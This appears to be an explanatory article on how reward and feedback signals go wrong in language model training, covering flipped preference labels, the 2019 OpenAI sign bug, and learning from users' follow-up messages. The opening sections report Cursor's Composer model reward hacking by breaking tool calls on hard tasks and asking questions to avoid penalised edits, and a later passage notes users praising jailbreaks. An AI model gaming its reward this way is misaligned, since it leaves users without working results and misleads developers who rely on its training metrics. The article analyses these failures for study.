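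The remaining data would show an improvement even though the model succeeded less often. With 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, a model that always tries would succeed 62 times out of 100. If it broke its tool calls on all the hard tasks, it would succeed only 54 times, but the training data would contain only the 60 easy tasks, so the success rate in the data would rise from 62% to 90%.

Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken tool calls as negative examples. In the invented numbers, a broken call then gets −1 and trying a hard task averages −0.6, so trying gets the higher reward on average.

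Composer also learned to avoid penalties by asking clarifying questions when an edit was risky, which looked more like good behaviour. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues do want it to ask when a request is unclear, since a question can prevent an hour of work on the wrong feature. But because of a quirk in the reward, which they don't describe, the incentive to ask never gave way to an incentive to edit. They write that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they hadn't intervened.

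They noticed the change by monitoring how often Composer edited code, then modified the reward until the rate stabilised. They don't give the new formula. Penalising every question would have been a poor fix because it would have pushed the model to guess.

Tab also gets a reward of 0 when it does nothing, which makes sense because a programmer who gets no suggestion can simply keep typing. But someone who has asked Composer to fix a bug is still waiting for the fix, so the same reward of 0 left out a real problem for Composer's users.

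### Can live users catch these failures?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score and nobody objects. Real users want working code and will react badly if they don't get it, so each attempted hack, in their words, "essentially becomes a bug report".

This is a reasonable argument for training on real use, but it depends on users' reactions reaching someone who can act on them. A user may well have been annoyed when Composer broke a tool call, but Cursor was discarding those examples. The post doesn't explain how Cursor discovered the broken calls. Cursor found the excessive questions by watching the editing rate, which measures the model's behaviour rather than users' complaints.

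Jackson and colleagues also write that increasing the reward leads to a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. Both of Composer's tricks worked because that condition was false. Live users gave Cursor a chance to notice the problem, and the short training cycle let it release a fix quickly, but users had to put up with the faulty versions in the meantime.

Reactions may become rarer as these models take on longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues expect people to come back every few hours or less often and judge a finished piece of work. They think this feedback will be clearer than reactions to single edits. But each reaction will cover more work, so discarding one example could remove evidence of several hours of failed work instead of one bad edit.

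## Reversed signs in reward code and preference labels

Sometimes people give clear feedback, but the software or the recorded label reverses it. The best-known case happened at OpenAI in 2019, when a bug in the training code made a language model produce the kind of output its human judges had rejected.

### The OpenAI sign bug

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to train GPT-2, an early language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Labellers picked the best of four short continuations, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit or offensive content as strongly negative, even if it expressed a positive attitude.

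While refactoring the code, which means reorganising it without intending to change what it does, the team reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. GPT-2 then learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage it was continuing. Ziegler and colleagues found this remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

The bug did so much damage partly because the human feedback was good. Labellers had consistently rejected explicit text, so the reward model could recognise it and score it very low, and the reversed sign turned the lowest scores into the highest. If the labels had been vague, reversing them would have pushed the model much less strongly towards any one kind of text.

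The researchers were asleep during the training run, so nobody stopped it, and they noticed the problem only when it had finished. They suggest copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a factory worker stop the production line, so that any labeller could halt a training run. This proposal suggests that labellers were seeing the explicit text while the model was still learning. If so, they could object only by giving low ratings, which the reversed sign turned into positive rewards.

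### Which signs produce which text

The intended objective is the one given earlier for RLHF:

r(text) − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

Either part can have the wrong sign. Suppose the original model gives a friendly sentence and a crude one a probability of e^−60 each, and a string of random words e^−260. A model that always wrote one of these would have p_new = 1, so the logarithm would be 60 for either sentence and 260 for the random words. With β = 0.1, the KL term is 6 or 26. Say the reward model scores the friendly sentence +2, the crude one −2 and the random words 0:

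| Sign of r | Sign of KL term | Friendly | Crude | Random words | Best-scoring text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | − (intended) | −4 | −8 | −26 | Friendly |
| − | − | −8 | −4 | −26 | Crude |
| + | + | 8 | 4 | 26 | Random words |
| − | + | 4 | 8 | 26 | Random words |

When the KL term has the wrong sign, the model is rewarded for moving away from natural language, and it can gain far more reward that way than by raising or lowering its score from the reward model. Removing the KL penalty can also produce gibberish. In a test without it, GPT-2 trained to produce positive text wrote strings such as "easily easily easily".

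Fluent bad text requires a reversed r and an intact penalty. The paper reports that the bug reversed both the reward and the penalty, which fits if "reward" means the whole objective, as it sometimes does in the paper. Reversing the whole objective would produce gibberish, as the paper says it usually does, but reversing the penalty a second time would restore it and leave only r reversed. If "reward" meant r alone, the two reversals would give the last row of the table, which is also gibberish.

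This reading fits everything in the account, and Writer, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the same one in a video script. It remains a reconstruction, because OpenAI never published the faulty code. OpenAI's blog post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the incident in nearly the same words as the paper. Neither explains how labellers gave explicit text "very low ratings" when their task was to pick the best of four texts. An earlier version of the task asked for ratings from 1 to 10, so the bug may date from then.

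### Sign errors in more capable systems

A random error in an AI system's objective will usually make the system pursue something irrelevant or nothing coherent. A sign error is potentially worse because the system keeps everything it has learned about what people want and pursues the opposite. If this argument is right, the danger grows as reward models become more accurate and the systems trained on them become more capable. Writer asks what would have happened if the model had been far more capable or already deployed, or if its worst behaviour had been more serious than producing text.

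A system with a completely reversed reward behaves badly from early in training, so its developers should notice and switch it off. Programmers know about sign errors and can easily check for them. A system that had to learn everything from a reversed reward would probably never learn enough to be dangerous.

The last reply is weaker for RLHF because RLHF starts with a model that already has most of its skills. GPT-2 could write fluently before the bug, and the penalty preserved that ability. Early detection also depends on someone checking the model's output, and nobody at OpenAI did until the morning. A much more capable model might even hide the problem, although it would need the skill and a reason to do so before anyone had read its output.

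The replies are still fairly convincing about a complete reversal, since someone reading a page of output would normally notice it. They are less reassuring about a reversal that affects one topic in ten, which can come from the preference labels even when the code is correct.

### Flips spread at random

Score each person's choice between two answers as +1 for A and −1 for B. If 90% of people prefer A, the average preference is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. Now suppose a fault reverses each label with probability e, whatever the label is about. A share 1 − e of the labels still averages +0.8, and the remaining share e averages −0.8:

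recorded average = (1 − e) × 0.8 − e × 0.8 = (1 − 2e) × 0.8

Random flips therefore multiply every average preference by 1 − 2e. If the fault reverses 20% of labels, the multiplier is 0.6 and the average falls to +0.48, so 74% of the labels favour A instead of 90%. In the reward model's formula, A's lead over B falls from 2.2 points to about 1.05. With enough data, the better answer would still score higher as long as the fault reversed fewer than half of all labels.

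The smaller lead keeps the chatbot closer to the original model and makes it learn less from people's preferences, because halving every reward has the same effect on the best solution as doubling β.

### Flips concentrated on one topic

Suppose a company collects 10,000 labels for an assistant that advises parents, and 1,000 of them concern doses of children's medicine. A faulty form swaps the two answers in 800 of those 1,000 and leaves the other topics alone. Only 8% of all the labels are wrong, but for the medicine questions the factor is 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. If 90% of parents preferred the answer with the correct dose, only 26% of the recorded labels do:

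| | Labels wrong overall | Factor for medicine | Factor for other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips spread evenly | 8% | +0.84 | +0.84 |
| Flips concentrated on medicine | 8% | −0.6 | +1 |

The average factor over all the labels is 0.84 in both rows, so an engineer who knows only the overall error rate can't tell whether the signal is slightly weaker or reversed for medicine. Testing the reward model on labels from the same form wouldn't reveal the difference either, since the test would mark the wrong dose as correct.

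The reward model may partly avoid the error if it applies what it learned from other topics, for example that people prefer accurate answers. But most of its thousand examples about medicine indicate the opposite, and a flexible model can learn to treat medicine as an exception.

Something similar happened to UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset whose judgments come from a language model. According to a model page on Hugging Face, some answers with highly negative written critiques had the top score of 10. The developers found the mismatch by sorting the answers by score and reading them, and narrowed the problem to about 2,000 cases. They then chose the best answers by the dataset's separate ratings instead of the faulty score. In an update to the page, dvilasuero reports that this changed the chosen answer for about half of the prompts. Not every change corrected a reversal,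 because two scoring methods can pick different good answers.

Labels can also skew in one direction without any bug. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that a single verdict on two UltraFeedback answers requires picking a winner even when one is more helpful and the other is safer. A developer who wanted the safer answer would find the "wrong" labels clustered on questions where helpfulness and safety conflict.

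### How many preference labels are wrong

Researchers usually estimate error rates from disagreement. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63% between researchers at the AI company Anthropic and its paid labellers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. If two people each independently mislabelled 25% of pairs, they would agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of them. But people can also disagree without either making a mistake, because they want different things.

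About 20% to 40% of preference labels are usually wrong, according to Gao, Alon and Metzler's *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024). AI judges haven't removed the problem. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), an AI judge's labels matched people's choices on 68% of 155,577 comparisons.

Wang and colleagues looked for individual wrong labels. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons, and averaged the models' scores for each pair of answers. In about 25% of pairs, the average score was higher for the answer labelled as rejected. They then had GPT-4 judge pairs from a separate validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the ten models' scores most strongly supported the label, but on only 16.4% of the 500 where the scores most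 strongly contradicted it.

The suspicious labels behaved like reversed ones. A reward model trained only on the most suspicious fifth of the data did worse than guessing, and reversing those labels improved it. *RLTHF* (2025) used the same approach, reversing 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a dataset of summaries, and the chatbots trained on the altered labels improved more on both datasets.

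These methods treat whatever most labels imply as the truth. That works well for careless mistakes, but it would also reverse the labels of a minority who had good reason to disagree, such as nurses who recognise a dangerous dose in an answer that everyone else finds helpful. This would introduce the kind of error that the methods are meant to remove.

Estimates also vary greatly with the dataset and the method. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran software that flags suspicious labels on five public datasets:

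| Dataset | Who judged | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) | People | 47.8% |

The HH-RLHF figure is well above the 25% that Wang and colleagues found. The SHP figure is hard to believe as an error rate. If random mistakes had reversed 48% of its labels, no reward model could match many more than 52% of them, yet Gao and colleagues list one that matched all but 26.3%. The software probably flagged many labels that are just hard to predict.

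Asking labellers to check their own work may not reveal reversed labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between AI answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, Wu secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They didn't object in 91% of those cases, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. Participants couldn't see the two answers side by side while explaining, which made the swap harder to notice, but a person reviewing old labels one at a time would be in the same position.

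### What wrong labels do to training

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of random label errors by treating a large reward model's judgments as correct, so they knew which labels were wrong. They trained a smaller language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on preference labels without a separate reward model. They then counted how often its answers beat those of the same model before DPO.

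When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of labels were wrong but did harm at 50%. The factor 1 − 2e roughly predicts this, since the training signal keeps the correct sign until half the labels are wrong but becomes very weak near that point. A stricter KL penalty generally did not help.

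Discarding uncertain pairs helped when errors were more common on closely matched pairs, even though it removed over half of the data. It did not help when labels were flipped at random. However, Gao and colleagues measured certainty with the same model that defined the correct labels, and a developer with access to that model wouldn't need the noisy labels.

Wu found that random flips are also hard to notice. Reversing 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The better answer's average lead in score shrank much faster, halving when 16% of labels were reversed for a small model and 33% for a larger one. With 50% reversed, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers worked no better than picking at random, but the score it gave the chosen answer still rose as the number of answers grew.

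Wu found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest answers nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing those on the 30% with the clearest differences left it largely intact. Wu attributes this to close pairs having the most influence on what a reward model learns. Gao and colleagues had found little difference between kinds of error, but in their simulations the correct label was the more likely one for every pair. Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, so the factor there was −1.

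Newer models can tolerate many errors in labels and rewards. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half of the labels with arbitrary ones lowered a reward model's benchmark score from 0.843 to 0.757, where guessing would score about 0.5. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained models to solve problems while rewarding them for a common wrong answer on many questions. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the rewarded answers were wrong, but Llama models tended to learn the wrong answers.

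*Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that models tolerate bad rewards on tasks that already suit them, and that some improve even with random rewards. Training may then mostly bring out an ability the model already had, so a developer who sees a Qwen model improve can't conclude that the rewards were right. The sign of the reward can still matter when a model has to learn people's tastes from the labels, because it has less existing ability to rely on.

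### A loss that allows for wrong labels

If a developer knows how often labels are wrong, training can correct for it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this by changing the loss. Let L_A be the ordinary loss for a label that favours A, which is −ln of the probability the model gives to A winning, and let L_B be the loss for a label that favours B. When the recorded label favours A, they use

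corrected loss = ((1 − e) × L_A − e × L_B) / (1 − 2e)

and swap L_A and L_B when it favours B. If A is truly better, the label favours A with probability 1 − e and B with probability e. In the average of the two corrected losses, the L_B terms cancel and L_A has the weight ((1 − e)² − e²) / (1 − 2e), which equals 1. On average, the model gets the loss it would have got from a correct label.

With e = 0.2 and a model that gives A a 90% chance, the ordinary losses are 0.105 for A and 2.303 for B. The corrected loss is −0.63 for a label that favours A and 3.03 for one that favours B. Their average, weighted 80% and 20%, is 0.105, the same as the ordinary loss for A.

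The correction can't recover information that the errors destroyed. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a limit on the trained model's error that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e), where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong, and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Keeping the same limit takes about 2.8 times as many labels when 20% are wrong as when none are, and 100 times as many when 45% are wrong.

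The method also assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong, and that this chance is below 50%. In the medicine example, a developer might correctly measure an overall error rate of 8% and set e = 0.08. The correction then divides every factor by 0.84, so the factor for medicine goes from −0.6 to about −0.71. The model learns the wrong doses more firmly than it would without the correction, as if the form had swapped 86% of the medicine labels instead of 80%.

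Later methods estimate a separate error rate for each example. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) does so partly from how confidently the model being trained separates the two answers. This can catch a careless mistake that contradicts the rest of the data, but it may miss reversed doses that the model has already learned, because the model will be confident about them.

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small set of labels known to be correct as an anchor, in the sense used earlier, because noisy labels alone generally aren't enough to determine each example's error rate. The method works on single reactions such as likes, and allows different rates for good answers recorded as bad and bad answers recorded as good. It outperformed earlier corrections in the paper's experiments, but its guarantee requires the two rates to add up to less than 100% for every example.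 If 80% of good medicine answers are recorded as bad and 80% of bad ones as good, the rates add up to 160% and the guarantee doesn't apply.

A developer who knew about the faulty form could reverse all 1,000 medicine labels and wouldn't need a special loss. Reversing them would leave 200 wrong and change the factor from −0.6 to +0.6. But a random check of 100 labels from the whole dataset would include only about ten on medicine, eight of them wrong. That would look like an ordinary error rate of 8% unless someone sorted the mistakes by topic.

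## Corrections and follow-up messages to chatbots

Chatbot users rarely compare answers for a developer, but they often react to an answer in their next message. A typed message can contain much more information than a click. If a customer writes "I said size 9" to a shoe store's chatbot, the message shows both what was wrong and what would have been right. But someone has to interpret the message before it can be used in training, and they can mistake negative feedback for positive.

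### What the next message can mean

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort follow-up messages into praise, four kinds of negative feedback, and messages with no feedback. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for trains from Leeds to York on Tuesday. The next message might be any of these:

| Type | Example | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | "Perfect, thanks" | The answer was good |
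| Rephrasing | "I need to get from Leeds to York on Tuesday" | The answer missed the request |
| Correction with the fix | "These are Thursday's trains, I asked for Tuesday" | The answer had the wrong day |
| Correction without the fix | "These times are wrong" | The answer had some mistake |
| Request for clarification | "Which of these are direct?" | The answer left something out |
| No feedback | "What's the weather like in York?" | Unclear |

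Some of these interpretations are less reliable than others. A user may say "thanks" out of politeness even when the chatbot has failed. Liu and colleagues count a request for clarification as negative, but a user who receives a good train timetable may also ask which trains are direct.

A message can also belong to two types. One user wrote "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", which praises the steps so far and complains that the rest are missing. Training rewards the chatbot for stopping early if a developer records this message as positive, and penalises the good steps if it is recorded as negative. The researchers found only 5 such messages among the 443 they labelled, and gave each a single label. Their written rule ranks the four negative types but is worded as if praise and criticism never occur together, so it doesn't determine which label this message should get.

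### How often people give feedback

Liu and colleagues labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people try out and compare chatbots. WildChat comes from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations. Feedback became more common as conversations went on:

| User's message | LMSYS, share with feedback | WildChat, share with feedback |
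|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

Most of the feedback in later messages was negative, and praise was rare. The LMSYS conversations can't show how common feedback is in general, since an earlier study had picked them because they contained feedback.

The WildChat figures also look too high. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Part of the difference comes from how they defined feedback, since they told the model to label a follow-up question neutral unless it showed a clear attitude. But when they checked a sample by hand, only 14% of the neutral messages had anything to do with the previous answer. Counting all of those as feedback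 would raise the total from 18% to about 30%, still far below the 92% in Liu and colleagues' table. The rest of the gap may come from that table's small sample of 34 conversations, in which nearly half the follow-up messages came from the fifth turn or later.

People can label these messages fairly consistently. Two of the researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations, and their agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.74 for whether a message was positive, negative or neutral, and 0.60 for the six detailed types.

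GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, did much worse when the researchers asked it to label the same conversations. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. It correctly judged whether a message contained feedback 41.6% of the time. About 67% of the messages in this test contained feedback, so a program that flagged every message would have been more accurate.

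The classifier's reported accuracy was 55.4% with three categories and 49.0% with six. These figures are inconsistent. Merging praise and criticism into a single "feedback" category can't make a correct label wrong, so accuracy with two categories should be at least as high as with three. Still, the classifier was weak on any of these measures. Each correction it missed would be lost as a training signal. Worse, only 26% of the messages it labelled as praise were praise, so the rest would have wrongly entered training as positive. Praise was so rare that this percentage is uncertain, and newer models are probably better at the task.

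Even correctly identified praise can be a poor training signal. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 requests whose answers drew praise with 1,000 random requests from each collection. In both, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic. On reading them, the researchers found that people tended to praise the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. Many of the praised LMSYS conversations were jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. Those users were encouraging the model to continue, and training on their praise would also encourage it to answer such requests.

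### Mixed results from training

Liu and colleagues next tested whether such feedback improves a model. They started with KTO, a method that makes praised answers more likely and criticised answers less likely without using what the user wrote.

They also tried to use the content of complaints. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to questions from the logs, sometimes from the question alone and sometimes from the question, the old answer and the user's complaint. They then trained two smaller models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers. They tested both models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. With data from WildChat, the scores were:

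| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and criticism | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random questions | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to questions that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that also use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

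Using the complaints gave the best scores on MT-Bench. On WildBench, it gave worse scores than ignoring them, and Vicuna fell below its original score. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions already state what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

Most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model. Mistral gained about 75 points on WildBench from training on new answers to random questions, without any feedback.

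The researchers also used a reward model to compare the new answers directly. On LMSYS, answers that used the complaint won only 19% of comparisons with answers written from the question alone when the reward model wasn't given the complaint, and 48% when it was. On WildChat, the figures were 9% and 44%. For example, if the complaint asked for labels on a chart's axis, a reward model that isn't given the complaint may not score the labeled version higher.

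The comparison was also slightly unfair to the answers that used the complaints. They started from an old answer by a weaker model, which may have made them worse, while the other answers were written from scratch.

### A judge that misses the repair

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that corrections are useful but that the usual tests fail to show it. They asked models to revise the same faulty answer with and without the user's feedback, so the feedback was the only difference.

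In one experiment, the researchers took 500 difficult questions with good answers and damaged each answer in four ways, for example by swapping a cause with its effect or removing an essential detail. In one illustration, a command that should delete only inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. They also had a model write short, casual complaints about each fault. The other experiment used 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations.

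They tested a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a smaller one, Qwen3-8B. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked whether each revision had dealt with the complaint:

| Faults fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted faults, smaller model | 49% | 81% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

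More detailed complaints helped more. For the smaller model, explaining how to fix a planted fault raised the success rate by 32 percentage points, describing the problem raised it by 17, and saying only "wrong" raised it by 10. For the larger model, the gains were about 9, 6 and 3 points.

The researchers then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better, without showing it the complaint. On real data, it usually chose the revision written without feedback. When only the revision written with feedback had fixed the fault, Gemini chose that revision in 34% of 215 cases from the larger model and 54% of 274 cases from the smaller one.

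In 63% of those 215 cases, the judge preferred the answer that still had the fault, so a developer who used this judge to make preference labels would create reversed signals.

The experiment with planted faults makes this more convincing, because those faults were real errors that a good judge should catch without help. The judge chose the repaired answer in 81% of the smaller model's cases but only 55% of the larger model's. It could usually recognize the faults, since it chose the original answer over its damaged copy at least 96% of the time. It did worse when the revisions also differed in other ways, perhaps because better style or layout outweighed the fault.

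A model may also be bad at spotting the mistakes it can't fix. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash judge revisions by Qwen3-8B in cases where Qwen had fixed the mistake only with feedback. Gemini chose the right revision 88% of the time when it could fix the mistake itself without feedback, and 72% of the time when it needed the feedback too. This is a problem for developers who hope to check human corrections with the model they are trying to correct.

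The results on real conversations are less certain. The model that checked for repairs agreed well with human annotators on planted faults (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24). Its check also measured whether a revision did what the user asked, which favours revisions written with access to the request. The judge may sometimes have been right to prefer the other revision, because it was given only the original question. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan, a vegan recipe isn't a better answer to the original question.

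Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried to remove such personal requests by using a model to classify the real feedback. They kept only the 47.9% classified as applying to everyone asking the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the model's classifications, so some personal requests probably remained.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' main finding, that a correction helps a model repair the answer it has just given, is well supported for planted faults and likely for real ones. It also weakens the evidence from Liu and colleagues' direct comparisons, which relied on a similar kind of judge. But it doesn't overturn Liu and colleagues' training results. Those were scored by a language model too, on MT-Bench and WildBench, but the questions were new, so there was no earlier complaint for it to overlook. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their finding to carry over to training, but they didn't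 train any models. A better judge also wouldn't change the finding that people praised successful jailbreaks.

### Sorting messages by satisfaction

Cursor counts dissatisfied follow-up messages when it compares versions of its programming model. Researchers have developed several ways to train models on such messages.

*WILDREWARD* turns them into labels for a reward model. A language model sorts each follow-up message into one of five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement, and clear satisfaction. Peng and colleagues drop the neutral messages and number the remaining levels from 1 to 4, which leaves about 186,000 examples. The reward model then estimates the chance that an answer would get more than 1, more than 2 and more than 3, and its score is

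score = 1 + P(level above 1) + P(level above 2) + P(level above 3)

If the three probabilities for an answer are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. This is the average level the model expects.

According to the paper, unclear messages count as neutral, so they should be excluded. But the instructions to the labelling model let it judge the chatbot's answer for itself when a message is unclear, and record positive engagement if the answer seems very good or rejection if it seems poor. The reward model then learns the labelling model's opinion as if it were the user's reaction.

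Suppose someone asks how to reset their router and gets clear steps that don't work on it. They give up and type "How do I contact the manufacturer?" The message shows no obvious attitude and the steps look correct, so the labelling model could record a failure as positive. This may not happen often, because another line in the labelling instructions reserves positive engagement for messages with clear positive emotion. Peng and colleagues don't report how many labels came about this way.

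A second rule can also turn a correction into approval. If the user praised one answer, the software looks up to two turns away for similar requests whose answers drew only a neutral message, and relabels those answers as positive. Suppose a user asks for Tuesday's trains, the chatbot lists Thursday's, and the user types "And on Tuesday?" The labelling model might take this for an ordinary follow-up question and label it neutral. The chatbot then lists the right trains, and the user types "Great, thanks". Because the two requests are similar, the software could then relabel the first answer as positive, even though it gave trains for the wrong day.

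This rule added about 12,310 positive examples, an increase of 29%. Peng and colleagues checked 20 of them and found that 90% fitted their assumption. With such a small sample, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%.

They also corrected 572 labels where users had complained about a justified refusal. These were only 0.3% of the data, but leaving them uncorrected cut the smaller reward model's score on a test of proper refusals from 90.4 to 28.5. The medicine labels in the earlier example had the same problem.

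Despite these weaknesses, the reward model did well on a difficult test of whether reward models prefer correct answers to stylish ones. The larger version scored 69.7, while the best of eight established reward models scored 62.8. On RewardBench, another well-known test, it scored lower than most of the eight.

Peng and colleagues also used it to train Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. The average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 for training with an established reward model. Most of the gain depended on scoring fresh answers during training, since scoring a fixed set of answers generated beforehand raised the average to only 58.6. This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues had less success with KTO, which learned directly from old answers by other models.

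### Comparing an answer with and without the reply

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, don't sort messages at all. Their method takes the answer that the user received and asks how likely the model would have been to write each word if it had known the user's reply in advance. For each word, the training signal is

signal = ln(probability with the reply / probability without it)

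Training makes words with a positive signal more likely and words with a negative signal less likely. This is called self-distillation because the model given the reply acts as a teacher for the same model without it.

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies "I said YES or NO only". The probabilities here are invented:

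| Part of the answer | Without the reply | With the reply | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 80% | 90% | +0.12 |
| the comma | 50% | 5% | −2.30 |
| water | 60% | 40% | −0.41 |

The model learns to keep "YES" and stop there. The comma receives most of the penalty because that is where the answer broke the instruction, while "water" is a fairly natural next word after a comma whatever the user wanted. A single negative label on the whole answer would also have penalised the correct "YES".

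Whether the complaint counts as negative depends on how the model uses the reply, because no step in this method explicitly gives it a negative sign. To get the second set of probabilities, the software adds the reply to the original question as a "future user message" and tells the model to use it as a guide. The model will avoid the extra words if it treats the reply as an instruction, but it may favor them if it treats the reply as a clue about what happened.

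Suppose the model is equally likely to write "YES" or the full sentence, and that 30% of users complain about the sentence but only 1% complain about "YES". After a complaint, the probability that the answer was the full sentence is 30/31, or about 97%. A model that updated on the complaint in this way would raise the probability of the sentence from 50% to 97%, which gives the sentence a signal of ln(0.97/0.5), about +0.66. Training would then reinforce the answer that caused the complaint.

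This possibility is also a problem for the paper's mathematical justification. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the method increases the user's hidden reward if the model updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and if a user's reply is more likely when the user values the exchange more. They describe these assumptions as idealised. The second usually fails for complaints, because people complain more about worse answers.

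In practice, the model seems to treat replies mainly as instructions. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, informal words such as "Hey" got strongly negative signals. Unrelated replies mostly produced signals near zero, though some were slightly positive. So when a user gives up on a bad answer and changes the subject, that answer can receive a slightly positive signal.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on a test of difficult mathematics and programming questions. When trained on randomly chosen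 conversations instead, Qwen3-8B improved less, reaching 50.7 on AlpacaEval and 84.5 on IFEval, and lost 0.6 points on the difficult questions.

In another experiment, a language model played a user who wanted short, casual answers for beginners. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user's tastes reversed after 250 exchanges, the trained model soon adapted. The method can therefore learn from clear feedback, but real people would probably be harder to learn from, because the simulated user always commented on the answer and never changed the subject.

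### Separating the parts of a message

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) divide each message into parts before training on it. Suppose the user who wanted Tuesday's trains replies, "I said Tuesday. Put the cheapest first. And what's the weather in York?" Li and colleagues would call the first part a Fix, a correction that every good answer to the original question must satisfy. The second is a Spec, a preference that fits the question but that a good answer doesn't have to meet. The third is Null, because it contains nothing to learn about the train question.

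The method trains two small add-ons to the same model. The first learns from Fixes through self-distillation, with a second term that keeps it close to the model's original behaviour, much as a KL penalty does. The second learns from Specs, and it reads the question and the first add-on's answer, then either leaves the answer alone or suggests a change. This way, one traveller's interest in cheap tickets shouldn't make the chatbot sort every timetable by price.

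When a user writes "Good answer" and then complains, splitting the message keeps the praise from cancelling the complaint. But a bare "this is wrong" counts as Null under the instructions because it doesn't request a particular change. The first add-on learns nothing from it, so it is a dropped signal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that even a complaint this vague helps a model find planted faults.

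The same complaint could train the second add-on as if it were approval. If a message has no Spec, the training example trains this add-on to leave the answer unchanged. So if the first add-on still lists Thursday's trains, the user's "this is wrong" produces an example in which the right response to that list is to change nothing. This follows from the method's rules, but the paper doesn't report a case of it. Leaving errors alone is partly intended, because the second add-on is only meant to add optional improvements, but no other part of the method uses the complaint either.

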